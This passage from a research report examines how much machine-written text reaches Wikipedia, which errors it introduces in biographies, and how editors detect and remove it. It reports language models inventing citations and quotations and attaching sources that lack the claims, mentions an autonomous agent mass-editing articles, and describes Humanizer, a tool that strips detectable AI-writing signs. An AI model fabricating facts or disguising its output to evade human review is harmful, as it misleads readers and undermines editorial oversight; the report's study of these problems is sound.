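| Links, flagged | 0.383 | 0.474 | 0.382 | 1.16 |
| Links, all new | 1.77 | 1.58 | 0.754 | 1.64 |

Flagged English articles had about a third fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles as a whole, and about a fifth as many links. The paper reports links per word, but 1.77 links per word is implausible, so the unit is presumably a mistake. The comparison still holds if the researchers used the same unit throughout. About a third of the 207 flagged English articles are probably false alarms, so the machine-written ones may differ from ordinary articles even more than the table shows. Inexperience may explain part of the gap, since newcomers probably add fewer links whether or not they use a model. In Italian, flagged articles had slightly more footnotes than the rest.

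The table counts articles flagged by either detector, so its shares are higher than the 5.4% for English above, and false alarms alone would produce a share of about 2%. Using each detector's results separately, Brooks and colleagues report lower rates in French, German and Italian than in English. The Italian share includes the 57 articles that one contributor had translated from French, and without them it falls to about 5%. The languages can't be ranked reliably, however, because GPTZero supported French but was not designed for German or Italian, and Binoculars misses more machine-written text in languages other than English.

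### Changes in existing articles

Editors can also use a language model to add or reword a paragraph in an existing article. Huang and colleagues looked for signs of this by counting words, so they did not have to decide whether any particular article was machine-written. Language models use some words, such as "crucial" and "additionally", more often than people do, so these words should have become more common in Wikipedia if models have revised part of it.

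Suppose that "crucial" used to appear 100 times per million words, and that a model's revisions raise this to 300. If the model had revised all of Wikipedia, the word would have gained 200 appearances per million. If it has gained only two, then the model has revised about 1% of the text. A single word is unreliable, because a change in topics could also make it more common, so Huang and colleagues combine many words:

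estimated share = Σ [(observed − expected) × expected × r] ÷ Σ (expected × r)²

"Observed" is how often a word appears now, and "expected" is how often it would appear without language models. The relative change that a model's revisions cause in a word's frequency is r. In the example, r is 2 because the word becomes 200% more common. Both sums run over all the chosen words. The formula in effect averages the shares calculated separately for each word, as with "crucial", giving the most weight to the words whose frequency a model changes most.

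Huang and colleagues calculated the expected frequencies by averaging those in the 2018, 2019 and 2020 versions of the pages. To measure r, they had GPT-4o mini revise the January 2022 versions of the opening sections of Featured Articles, the articles that Wikipedia's editors consider best. The only instruction was "Revise the following sentences".

Wikipedia's vocabulary also changes for reasons unrelated to language models. Huang and colleagues therefore made the same estimate for 2018 to 2022, when it should have been close to zero, and fitted a straight line to the results. They extended the line to 2025 and subtracted it from the later estimates. They also tried 800 combinations of thresholds for how common a word had to be and how strongly the model had to favor it, and kept those that gave the steadiest results before 2023.

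The method was applied to eight subjects: art, biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics, philosophy, physics and sports. They ranged in size from 31,132 articles in philosophy to 55,121 in computer science. The estimated influence of language models reached about 1% in some subjects and slightly more in a few.

An effect this small is hard to separate from ordinary change. The straight line is fitted to only five yearly points and extended three more years, so a slight bend in the trend could create or hide a 1% effect. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that different words and different texts give different estimates. People who read a lot of machine-written text may also start using its vocabulary in their own writing. The method would miss text from a model that does not overuse the chosen words, or from one that an editor had told to write plainly.

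Huang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash used fewer auxiliary verbs when they revised articles, and that the use of these verbs in real articles fell slightly between 2020 and 2025. Most other measures of style in real articles also moved toward the models' style, but use of the passive voice did not. These changes are consistent with some influence from language models, but they cannot show how much, because Wikipedia's style has always changed.

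The 1% is consistent with the 5% for new articles, because new articles are a small part of each subject. Suppose a subject has 50,000 articles, 3,000 of them created after the release of ChatGPT. If 5% of those 3,000 are machine-written, that is 150 articles, or 0.3% of the subject. The rest of the 1% would have to come from edits to older articles or from error in the method.

### Pangram's figures for 2025 and 2026

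The highest estimates come from Ellia Lebleu, a founding member of WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that looks for machine-written text on Wikipedia. She worked with Pangram to produce the estimates, which cover new English material, and shared them in an interview with the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, which summarizes the interview, Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% or 16% in early 2026. Drafts are pages where people, often newcomers, prepare an article before more experienced editors review it.

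Lebleu called the figures a "very conservative lower bound" and said that Pangram had raised no false alarms on Wikipedia text from before ChatGPT. IBTimes UK does not give the number of pages or the version of Pangram, separate articles from drafts, or say whether the count includes pages that editors deleted within a few days. No dataset or description of the method seems to accompany the figures, so outsiders cannot reproduce them.

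Other tests support the claim about false alarms. In a test reported in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from a period that the researchers treat as free of machine-written text. Wiki Education, which helps students and others edit Wikipedia, ran years of past student work through Pangram before adopting it. The organization's chief technology officer reported no flags from before ChatGPT's launch, according to its *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). If Pangram is this accurate on new articles, false alarms account for almost none of the 20%.

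There is less evidence on how much Pangram misses. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested it on 105 articles from websites known for publishing machine-written text, and it missed 31%, about the same as GPTZero. The researchers assumed all 105 were machine-written but could not confirm it, so the real miss rate may be lower. If Pangram also missed 31% of machine-written pages on Wikipedia, the true share in late 2025 would have been about 29%.

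Pangram's detection rate in the same test depends on what counts as a flag. Pangram labeled 17 of the 105 articles as possibly or likely to involve AI, and the researchers reclassified 14 of these as machine-written. The detection rate is 69% with those 14 and 55% without them. If Lebleu's figures include pages with some machine-written passages, they cover more than entirely machine-written articles.

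One of Lebleu's two explanations for the decline in early 2026 is that Wikipedia's new rules discouraged people from using language models. The first rule, a guideline against generating new articles from scratch, fits the timing better than the second because it took effect on 24 November 2025 (Willison 2025). The second, a broader ban on generating or rewriting articles, came from a vote on 20 March 2026, according to Futurism's *Wikipedia Editors Tried and Tried to Work With AI Content*. If "early 2026" means January to March, the ban came too late to explain much of the decline.

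Her other explanation is that language models are improving faster than the detectors. A modest loss of accuracy would be enough to explain the decline. If the true share of machine-written pages stayed the same and Pangram's detection rate fell from 90% to 70%, the flagged share would drop from 20% to about 15.6%. The rules could also have lowered the detection rate, since people who know their text may be deleted have a reason to disguise it. Testing the same version of Pangram on articles written by the models people were using in each period would help separate the two explanations.

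Wiki Education saw a similar decline among its students. Pangram flagged almost none of their text before ChatGPT and a growing share afterwards, peaking in the spring term of 2025. In the autumn, the organization began warning students when their text was flagged and giving them more guidance. The share then fell to just above 10%, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). The decline makes it more plausible that rules and warnings reduce the use of language models, although the students got personal emails and most Wikipedia editors do not. The evidence is inconclusive because Wiki Education, by its own account, has no good way to measure how much machine-written text Pangram misses.

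The students could have affected Lebleu's figures. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia come through the organization, and Lebleu said that most flagged submissions come from new editors. But most of the flagged student text was in sandboxes and other personal pages, which a count of new articles and drafts may leave out.

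Pangram also has a commercial interest in the results, since its software is worth more if people believe machine-written text is common and Pangram can find it. The low false positive rates in other tests make it unlikely that the company has greatly exaggerated the total, but they don't show whether the pages were a fair sample. A list of the pages with their scores would let others check this.

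### Which estimates can be compared

| Source | Date | Text examined | Method | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and colleagues | August 2024 | 2,909 new English articles | GPTZero | Articles flagged as entirely machine-written | 5.4%, or 4.0% after subtracting false alarms |
| Brooks and colleagues | August 2024 | The same articles | Binoculars | Articles flagged as machine-written | 3.3%, or 2.3% after subtracting false alarms |
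| Huang and colleagues | January 2025 | Articles in eight subjects, mostly written before ChatGPT | Word frequencies | Estimated share of text that a model revised | About 1% in some subjects |
| Lebleu, in IBTimes UK | Late 2025 | New English articles and drafts | Pangram | Flagged pages | About 20% |
| Lebleu, in IBTimes UK | Early 2026 | New English articles and drafts | Pangram | Flagged pages | 15–16% |
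| Wiki Education | Since autumn 2025 | Text by students in its program | Pangram | Share of added text flagged | Just above 10% |

GPTZero and Binoculars ran on the same articles, so their results are directly comparable. Lebleu's two figures are comparable only if Pangram's software and the mix of articles and drafts stayed the same.

The estimates for August 2024 and late 2025 used different detectors and different sets of pages, so the fourfold increase between them may not reflect a fourfold rise in machine-written articles. The change of detector probably explains only a little of the increase. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 392 of 500 news articles that Pangram had labeled as machine-written and 490 of 500 that it had labeled as human. At those rates, GPTZero would flag about 17% of a collection in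 which Pangram flags 20%.

That comparison counted mixed texts as machine-written, whereas Brooks and colleagues used only GPTZero's probability that a model had written the whole article. Their stricter criterion would lower the 2024 figure. Including drafts probably raises the later figures, since drafts come largely from newcomers. The share of machine-written pages very likely grew between 2024 and 2025, but the size of the increase can't be determined from these figures.

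The figures understate how much machine-written text people post, because they omit pages that editors deleted before the researchers collected their sample. They may also overstate how much stays on Wikipedia, because they include pages that editors deleted afterwards. Bayer criticized Brooks and colleagues for not reporting how many of the flagged articles survived. For example, if five of 100 new articles are machine-written, and editors delete three of those five and ten of the other 95, two of the remaining 87 articles (2.3%) are machine-written. An evaluator who downloads a snapshot some months later needs the share that remains after deletions.

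The counts of new pages also leave out edits to existing articles. This is a serious gap for tests of claims about people, because many of the people in these tests had a Wikipedia article before ChatGPT existed, and machine-written text can reach those articles only through later edits. Wiki Education reports that a writing instructor at the University of Notre Dame found some by accident, when Pangram flagged her students' work and the flagged text turned out to predate their edits. Of the estimates in the table, only the one by Huang and colleagues covers edits to existing articles across Wikipedia, and its eight subjects did not include biographies.

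## What errors does machine-written text bring into articles, especially about people?

Machine-written text makes tests of factual accuracy less reliable mainly when the text is false. The fullest check of such text on Wikipedia is Wiki Education's review of its own programs, published in January 2026. Its staff found that more than two-thirds of the articles Pangram had flagged failed verification, while only 7% cited nonexistent sources. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for biographies, so the evidence about people consists of a few cases and some reasons to expect more errors about little-known people.

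### Four kinds of failure

The table shows four ways a sentence about Edda Korvald, the invented bridge engineer, could go wrong.

| Failure | Sentence in the article | What a reader finds at the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | She won a national engineering prize | A book that does not exist |
| Unrelated source | She won a national engineering prize | A real paper about salmon farming |
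| Relevant source without the claim | She won a national engineering prize | A real newspaper profile of Korvald that does not mention a prize |
| Vague or inflated wording | She played a pivotal role in the region's development | A real profile with the specific fact, that she designed the Halsvik bridge |

None of the three citations shows whether Korvald won the prize. Wikipedia's editors use the tag "failed verification" both when a source is unrelated and when it is relevant but lacks the claim. The second kind of error is much harder to catch.

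In 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* (2024), founding members of WikiProject AI Cleanup described an article of more than 2,000 words about Amberlihisar, an Ottoman fortress that never existed. The article had sections on the fortress's construction, its sieges and the damage from Russian bombardment in the First World War. Its citations were neatly formatted but referred to works that do not exist. It also made a false claim about a real person by naming the sultan Mehmed the Conqueror as the builder.

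The volunteers' example of an unrelated source comes from the article on *Estola albosignata*, a Brazilian beetle. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) reports that machine-written paragraphs in the beetle article cited real German and French works on other subjects. Lebleu told 404 Media that the French work was a journal article about a crab and never mentioned the beetle.

Wiki Education's staff found many articles that cited relevant sources for claims those sources did not contain, but they did not publish individual sentences. The Wikipedia sentence about Sajid Nadiadwala's awards had the same problem, but nothing indicates that a language model wrote it.

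A statement may be true even when its wording is inflated. Editors argue in Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, in a passage quoted by Literary Hub, that models replace rare, specific facts with common, flattering descriptions. This fits how the models work, because they tend to produce likely words and an unusual fact is by definition unlikely. DeFAANGed's *Wikipedia on how to spot AI-generated writing* reproduces typical phrases from the guide, including "marking a pivotal moment" and "solidify its role as a regional hub". Models may attach such phrases even to a place name's origin or a population figure.

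Inflated wording tends to lower a model's score, but an error that the article and the model share raises it. If an editor has a model rewrite Korvald's article and the new version omits the Halsvik bridge, a biography that correctly credits her with the bridge will lose a point.

### Wiki Education's review

In the first half of 2025, Wiki Education's staff noticed more and more text with typical signs of machine writing, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. They were more concerned about whether the facts were right than about the style, which other editors could fix. The organization's chief technology officer used Pangram to check all 3,078 new articles that people in its programs had created since 2022, and it flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%. About half the staff then spent a month that summer reviewing the flagged articles.

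Only 7% of the 178 flagged articles, or about 12, cited nonexistent sources, which was fewer than expected. The rest cited real and relevant sources. But more than two-thirds of the 178, or at least 119, failed verification, meaning that a cited source did not contain the information attributed to it. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every sentence with a citation failed.

A sentence that fails verification may still be true, because a model can attach the wrong source to a true fact. Staff could not tell from the source alone whether the statement was true. Wiki Education's figures therefore show that the text is unreliable, but not how many false statements it contains. FActScore does not open citations, so among the sentences that fail verification, only the false ones can make its scores wrong.

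The review also covered only flagged articles, so it does not show how often sentences in the other 2,900 would have failed. Many authors in these programs are new to Wikipedia, and beginners who write every word themselves also misread sources or put footnotes in the wrong place. Staff reviewers knew that Pangram had flagged every article they checked, which may have made them stricter. Mixing in some unflagged articles, without telling the reviewers which were which, would have dealt with both problems.

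Ordinary carelessness seems an unlikely explanation for articles in which almost every cited sentence fails verification, because a beginner who has read the sources should get some of the sentences right.

### Why unsupported claims are hard to catch

A program can find many fabricated citations without interpreting the article. According to The Decoder, the signs Wikipedia's editors look for include broken links, fake DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) and ISBNs with an invalid check digit. The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN is calculated from the other twelve, so a number made up at random has a nine in ten chance of failing the check. Links to real web pages also break, but the Internet Archive often has copies of those pages, and it has none of invented ones.

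None of these checks works when the source is real. Somebody has to open it and look for the claim, and confirming that a claim is missing takes longer than finding one that is there. One sentence is enough to confirm that Korvald won a prize, but a reader has to go through all of a 300-page book to be sure it does not mention the prize. The source may also be behind a paywall or, like the paper about the crab, in a language that most of the article's readers do not know.

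Readers can often tell from the title that a cited source is unrelated, but they can't tell that way whether a relevant source supports the claim. Wiki Education's staff write that most of the edits they removed looked acceptable at first, and that they understood the problem only after trying to verify the information.

Later edits can hide the problem further. The volunteers' manual, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, describes editors who repeatedly correct invented facts or mismatched sources in somebody else's text without realizing that a model wrote it. Each correction makes the article look more carefully edited, although the unchecked sentences may be just as bad.

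### Are invented sources becoming rarer?

In 2024, Lebleu said fake citations were especially harmful because they might go unnoticed for months. By October 2026, she thought they had become much rarer because models can now retrieve real sources. But IBTimes UK reports her saying that a model can find a real source and still get its content "completely wrong", and that unsupported citations are "extremely commonplace".

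A language model without retrieval generates a citation one token at a time, like any other text, so it can combine a real journal with a likely title and year to cite an article that may not exist. A model with retrieval can copy the address of a page it has found, so the source exists. But the model still generates the sentence before the citation, and it may add details that aren't on the page, either because it absorbed them in training or because they fit the context.

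Wiki Education's results match Lebleu's description of the current mix, but they do not show a change over time. The 7% covers articles from several years, and the organization has not broken it down by term. If most of the roughly 12 articles with invented sources date from 2023, that would support her. Wiki Education's update on the first half of 2026 reports that chatbots still often cite sources that do not contain the claims and that text flagged by Pangram is still likely to fail verification, but it gives no new percentages for either problem.

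Measurements of scientific papers seem to show the opposite. Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers and counted a reference as fabricated if its title was missing from four large databases. They found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. They suspect that language models are the main reason for the increase, but do not rule out other causes, such as more activity by paper mills, which sell fake research.

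Both trends can be real, because the number of invented references depends on how many people use models and how often the models invent them. Suppose models supply references for 2% of papers, and one in ten of those papers contains a fake. Then 20 in every 10,000 papers contain a fake. If models later supply references for 30% of papers, and only one in fifty of those contains a fake, the number rises to 60. Fabricated citations on Wikipedia could likewise have increased in number while becoming rarer within machine-written text.

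Two studies found a sharp rise in fabricated references in scientific papers from mid-2024, but the number of fakes is less certain. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 in just over three years of papers. A preprint described in ERR Novaator's *Analüüs* (2026), from the science desk of Estonia's public broadcaster, puts the number at almost 147,000 for 2025 alone, in a collection of similar size. The preprint covers other archives as well as biomedical papers, and fields such as computer science appear to have more fakes, but a 36-fold difference suggests that the two teams also count differently. Neither rate applies to Wikipedia, because researchers cite far more works than a typical Wikipedia editor does.

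### Why little-known people are most at risk

In the FActScore tests, ChatGPT's biographies were far less accurate for obscure people than for famous ones. It wrote them from memory, and a current model that looks things up should do better. But retrieval helps only if the sources contain the facts. A lower-league footballer may appear in a few match reports that do not mention a birthplace, a school or a later career. Encyclopedia articles usually cover all of these, so a model asked to write one may fill the gaps with guesses.

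Shared names cause another kind of error. Suppose a local newspaper once reported on a town councillor who was also called Edda Korvald. A model searching for the engineer could find this story and write that the engineer sat on the council. A volunteer who follows the citation will see the right name and office, so the false sentence may pass verification. To catch the error, the volunteer would have to notice that the story is about someone else, which is difficult when hardly anything is known about either woman.

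Articles about little-known people also have fewer readers who could spot a mistake. Hoaxes written by people show how long an error can last in such articles. In June 2008, somebody posted a biography of Jacob Isaacson, supposedly an American composer who died in 1980. It stayed on Wikipedia for more than 17 years before an editor nominated it for deletion.

These are reasons to expect more errors, but confirming the pattern would require checking machine-written biographies of people at different levels of fame, as Min and colleagues did for text that models wrote on request.

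### What a false statement can do to a living person

A person can lose a job or a friendship over a false claim about a crime long before anyone corrects it. Wikipedia's rules require editors to remove such claims at once if they lack a good source. A wrong office, school or date looks harmless, so editors have less reason to check it, but it can make an honest person's CV look false. If an article wrongly gives a date of death for a living person, editors might later apply looser rules to that person, because the policy on living people covers the dead for two years at most.

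False quotations are particularly convincing because readers take quotation marks to mean that somebody recorded the words. In *Des sites d’infos usurpent mon nom et m’attribuent des citations hallucinées*, Manach, a journalist who investigates machine-written news sites, describes a trade magazine that quoted him recommending a university course he had never heard of. He learned of it when another journalist, who had signed up for the course, asked for his opinion. The article's author could not say where the quotation came from, and Manach believes that a language model invented it.

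The technology magazine Ars Technica also published invented quotations, which it attributed to the programmer Scott Shambaugh. In a statement reproduced by OSNews, the magazine's editor-in-chief admits that an AI tool generated them. Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI programs, and he guesses that the tool made up plausible quotations when it could not open the page.

Both publishers removed the quotations. If a Wikipedia editor had copied one before then, the sentence would have passed verification because the cited source contained those words. Checking citations catches mismatches between a Wikipedia article and its source, but not errors in the source itself.

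An invented reference can also misrepresent the person it names as its author. According to a preprint described by ERR Novaator, fabricated references often name real scientists, usually well-known ones who have published a lot. Nature (2026) reports that Guillaume Cabanac, a French computer scientist, found a citation to what looked like his own work. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the citation gave *Nature* as the journal, and the DOI did not lead to his preprint. Prominent people may therefore face more of this kind of error, even if their biographies are more accurate.

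### Documented cases on Wikipedia

Well-documented cases of machine-written falsehoods about named people on Wikipedia are hard to find. Brooks and colleagues identified a flagged biography of the Albanian military leader Elez Isufi, but they studied why its creator posted it and did not list its factual errors. Wiki Education does not separate biographies from its other articles. The shortage of cases does not show that such errors are rare, because deleted pages are hidden from the public and researchers have good reasons not to repeat false claims about living people.

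The longest list of affected names shows how easily people can blame the wrong cause. In *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited*, an opinion piece in *The Signpost*, Polygnotus (2026) looked for absurd citations to biomedical research. Polygnotus collected the titles of entries numbered 1 to 1,000 in PubMed, a database of such research, and used a program to find Wikipedia articles containing them. Claude then removed the cases in which the paper might be relevant. Hundreds of articles remained, including many biographies. The biography of Vivian Hunt, a business executive, appears 18 times in the published list, for papers on subjects such as liver enzymes and crustacean nerves.

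Polygnotus blamed ChatGPT for the irrelevant citations, but other editors soon traced two of them to years before ChatGPT existed. Somebody had added one to an article on air pollution in Delhi in 2019. The other, a paper about rat livers in a list of Disney television films, dated from 2020. The editors pointed to a fault in VisualEditor, Wikipedia's word-processor-like editing tool. Between 2018 and 2023, the fault led many people to insert PubMed entries with low numbers by accident.

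Some of the citations may still come from language models, since nobody in the discussion dated all of them. But the list is only evidence that biographies contain irrelevant citations, not that language models wrote them. The AI Cleanup manual tells volunteers to find the edit that added any suspicious text and check that it dates from 2023 or later. It says that searching for typical signs of machine writing turns up older text "startlingly often".

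### How often human editors miscite

The closest thing to a human baseline comes from *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), which compared claims in Wikipedia biographies of notable people with the publicly accessible sources they cite. About 27% of the claims examined in the main text had no support in those sources. The opening sections are meant to summarize the rest of the article, but about 20% of their claims had no support there. For more than 80% of the opening claims, the researchers could not trace support through the main text to a cited source.

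Some of these biographies may contain machine-written text, so people may not have made all the mistakes behind the 27% figure. But language models appear to have written only a small part of the text in existing articles by early 2025, so people probably made most of them. The problem also predates ChatGPT. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (2022) describes SIDE, a program that looks for better sources for Wikipedia's claims. Human annotators compared its suggestions with the existing citations, and the researchers re-examined 136 of those citations in which the annotators had found no evidence for the claim. These cases can't be used to estimate an overall error rate, because the test included only claims for which SIDE rated its own suggestion above the existing source.

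The 27% cannot be compared directly with Wiki Education's two-thirds, because the first is a share of claims and the second is a share of articles. If each cited claim had a 27% chance of failing, independently of the others, an article with ten of them would have a 96% chance of containing at least one failure (1 − 0.73¹⁰). Almost every human-written article would therefore fail if one failed claim were enough. Wiki Education does not say how many bad sentences made an article fail, but its staff evidently meant something worse than a single failure. A better comparison is with their finding that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles. That rate is far above 27%, although their articles were new and covered many subjects, while Walden and colleagues studied biographies.

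Some machine-assisted text is accurate. More than two-thirds of Wiki Education's flagged articles failed verification, but the rest did not, although Pangram may have flagged a few of these by mistake. Brooks and colleagues found well-cited articles among those flagged in 2024. When Pangram flags a participant's text, Wiki Education now removes it from the live article and asks the participant to quote the source passage behind each claim. Staff accept the text if the participant can do this. Checking each claim against its source lets a person correct mistakes that they would pass on by pasting a model's output unread.

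People could still be responsible for most of Wikipedia's bad citations even if language models have a much higher failure rate. Suppose that 90% of cited claims fail in machine-written articles and 27% in human-written ones, and that each article has the same number of claims. If 5% of new articles are machine-written, they would contain about 15% of the failed citations in new articles. If 20% are, they would contain about 45%. People would account for nearly all the failed citations in existing articles, where machine-written text is rarer.

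This calculation covers failed citations, and the proportions could differ for false statements. A person who cites the wrong page has often read the fact somewhere, while a model may have made up both the fact and its connection to the source. If so, a larger share of the machine-written claims with failed citations would be false, but nobody seems to have checked such claims from both groups against other sources.

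## How do English Wikipedia's editors find and remove it, and how well does that work?

Editors usually notice suspicious wording first, then check the article's sources and history, tag it, and repair or delete it. They tagged at least 11,780 pages between October 2024 and September 2026. Since March 2026, a guideline has banned nearly all use of language models to write articles. Editors can remove an obvious case almost immediately, but nobody seems to have measured how much they miss, how often their tags are right, or how long AI-written text stays up.

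### From suspicion to deletion

Suppose a new account posts a long article about Edda Korvald, the invented bridge engineer. A volunteer who checks new pages reads that her bridge "stands as a testament" to the region's spirit. The volunteer also sees that the account posted eleven other biographies that evening, far faster than anyone could read the sources they cite. Neither clue proves that AI wrote the article, because people wrote clichés long before ChatGPT, and somebody might have spent months preparing the twelve articles before posting them.

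The volunteer next opens the revision history. Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide recommends finding the edit that introduced the text, because an early version sometimes contains stronger evidence that someone has since removed. This evidence may include a chatbot's remarks to its user, or Markdown, formatting symbols that chatbots often produce and Wikipedia does not use. Korvald's article has only one version, so the volunteer moves on to the citations. One leads to a paper about salmon farming, and the newspaper profile cited for her engineering prize does not mention a prize.

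Under the guide, volunteers may also run a detector, but they may not accuse someone based on its score alone. A mid-range score is weak evidence, because other editors may have changed the passage and Wikipedia's markup confuses some detectors.

The volunteer now adds the "AI-generated" tag, which displays a warning banner on the article and puts the page in a public category of suspected cases. The volunteer can also include a reason and a link to the edit that added the text. The tag doesn't change the article's wording, so the false prize is still there, and an evaluator who extracts only the article's sentences may lose the warning.

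Because the account has posted twelve biographies, the volunteer also reports it on the AI noticeboard, where others can help check the remaining eleven. The account's owner gets one of four levels of standard warning. What happens to the article depends on whether Korvald merits one and how bad the text is.

| Outcome | When editors choose it | What happens to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The subject merits an article and somebody will check it | Editors remove invented citations along with the claims attached to them, and make the rest match its sources |
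| Reduction to a stub | The subject merits an article but the text is not worth saving | A few sentences remain |
| Move to draft space | A reviewer of new pages expects that somebody can fix it | It leaves the encyclopedia but may return |
| Proposed deletion | Nobody is likely to object | It goes without a full discussion |
| Deletion discussion | Editors may disagree | It can stay up for a week while they discuss it |
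| Speedy deletion | The page shows that no human reviewed it | An administrator can delete it at once |

Editors would probably send Korvald's article to a deletion discussion or move it to draft space. According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, speedy deletion is exceptional, and editors don't intend it to be their main remedy.

### WikiProject AI Cleanup and the signs of AI writing

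Lebleu and others founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, the volunteer group behind the noticeboard, in December 2023. She recalls in NPR's *Wikipedia editors publish new guide to help readers detect entries* that they had begun to see many articles whose style did not match Wikipedia's. The group also maintains the guide to signs of AI writing, which lists suspicious features with real examples.

The signs of AI writing have changed along with the models. Some early articles contained a chatbot's remarks, and others relied on a few stock words and phrases. According to the AI Cleanup guide, text that overuses "delve" and "stands as a testament" probably dates from 2023 or early 2024. Volunteers can find such text with Wikipedia's ordinary search box. Searching for two typical words together, such as "fostering" and "pivotal", brings up fewer false matches than searching for one.

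Volunteers later paid more attention to sentence structure. In 2024 and 2025, models often ended a plain fact with a comma and an empty comment, as in "The bridge opened in 1988, underscoring its importance to the region." The guide gives a search pattern for a comma followed by a word ending in "ing" and then "its". Other signs include lists of three, "not X but Y" constructions, and roundabout substitutes for "is" and "are". These patterns can persist after models' vocabulary changes, but people use them too, so a volunteer has to judge whether there are too many.

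Anyone who wants to avoid detection can also read the list. Morgenstern and colleagues describe Humanizer, an add-on for AI agents that turns Wikipedia's list into numbered patterns for a model to remove from text. More than 63,400 users of the software site GitHub had starred it by 3 November 2026. Running Korvald's biography through such a tool could remove "stands as a testament" and leave the false prize in place. The published signs therefore work best on people who don't try to hide their use of AI.

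### The rules and what each one covers

In 2023, editors considered banning machine-written text, but many thought a ban too harsh because the tools could save them time. In August 2025, editors adopted the first of the present rules, G15, titled "LLM-generated pages without human review". According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, it lets an administrator quickly delete a machine-written article that meets certain criteria. It can also apply to drafts.

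G15 requires evidence that nobody checked the page before posting it. A sentence such as "Up to my last training update" is good evidence, because anyone who had read the page would have removed it. Citations that no reviewer could have accepted, such as references to works that plainly do not exist, also count. Suspicious style is not enough. A fluent article that cites real, relevant sources for claims they don't support would not normally qualify either, although this was the most common problem in Wiki Education's review. The information page calls G15's detailed conditions "fairly technical" and notes that they seldom apply.

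The first rule on what people could write with language models, which G15 had not addressed, took effect on 24 November 2025. Under the wording that Willison quotes, language models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". The rule did not cover using a model to add paragraphs to an existing biography or to rewrite the whole article. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that many editors saw the rule as a placeholder.

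A first attempt to replace it with a fuller guideline failed, although the discussion showed support for a better one along the same lines. Lebleu, who proposed the version that passed, gives this history in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* and adds that a growing number of complaints to administrators involved language models and that editors were overwhelmed. In early March 2026, according to Adair, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages. Lebleu told him that an AI agent can work nonstop and do far more damage than a person who uses a language model.

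Editors adopted the new guideline on 20 March 2026. 404 Media reported a vote of 40 to 2, and Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* repeats that figure, citing 404 Media. Other reports give 44 to 2. By either count, at least 95% of those who voted were in favor.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content", in new and existing articles alike. It has two exceptions:

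- Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing. They must review each suggestion, and the model may not add content of its own. The first version called these "refinements", and later wording narrowed them to "basic copyedits".
- Editors may use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they follow a separate guideline. According to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*, they must know the source language well enough.

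The information page gives copyediting a narrow meaning. A model may correct spelling and punctuation, cut a redundant word or split an overlong sentence, but it may not rephrase a paragraph. Someone writing about Korvald could therefore have a model fix typos, but could not give it notes on the Halsvik bridge and paste the resulting paragraph into the article, even in a draft. They could also ask a model for an outline or have it check the article for internal contradictions.

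According to the information page, editors can also remove text without identifying a particular error once they are certain or nearly certain that a model wrote it. Anyone who wants to keep the text must then show that it complies with Wikipedia's policies. However, the origin is "very often" uncertain, according to a footnote. The page explains practice and is not a rule, so editors can dispute this reading. Even the ban is a guideline, which allows occasional exceptions, although much of the press called it a policy.

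Editors need stronger evidence to sanction a person than to question a text. The guideline requires more than stylistic signs for a sanction, because some people naturally write like a language model. It recommends checking whether the text follows the content policies and reviewing the person's other recent edits.

Since March, the ban has also covered edits to older biographies, which is that month's most important change for tests of claims about people. The ban is hardest to enforce on these edits because detectors often miss single AI-written paragraphs.

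### What the tags show

In the largest study of this work, from the University of Vermont, Morgenstern and colleagues collected 11,882 uses of the "AI-generated" tag on 11,780 pages, from October 2024 to September 2026. They did not test whether the tags were right, so their figures measure how often editors suspected AI writing and can't be converted into a number of machine-written articles. They used public revision histories, which Wikipedia hides when a page is deleted, so the data probably omit many articles that editors tagged and then deleted.

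Editors placed 2,717 of the tags in the 14 months before December 2025, or about 194 a month. They placed the other 9,165 in the following ten months, or about 917 a month. More machine-written text may explain part of this nearly fivefold increase, but editors had also just adopted their first guideline against it and may have searched harder. Pages tagged in 2024 have also had more time to be deleted, which removes them from the data.

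Three editors placed about 70% of the tags that the researchers could trace to an editor, or roughly 7,700. The other 794 editors averaged about four each. If one of the three is wrong about what machine writing looks like, hundreds or thousands of pages may carry a wrong tag.

About half the tags came with a reason. Coders read all 6,046 reasons and sorted them into five groups. The first covered features of the text, such as formatting or the use of "highlight" as a verb. The second covered content, including promotional claims and citations to works that do not exist. The third covered the author, such as their earlier use of AI, and the fourth covered general impressions, such as "AI-esque". The fifth covered outside evidence, such as the list of signs, the noticeboard or a detector's score.

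The reasons changed considerably within a year.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons that name a feature of the text | About 80% (December 2025) | Under 20% (September 2026) |
| Reasons that cite the noticeboard | Under 25% in every month through June 2026 | 53–70% from July |
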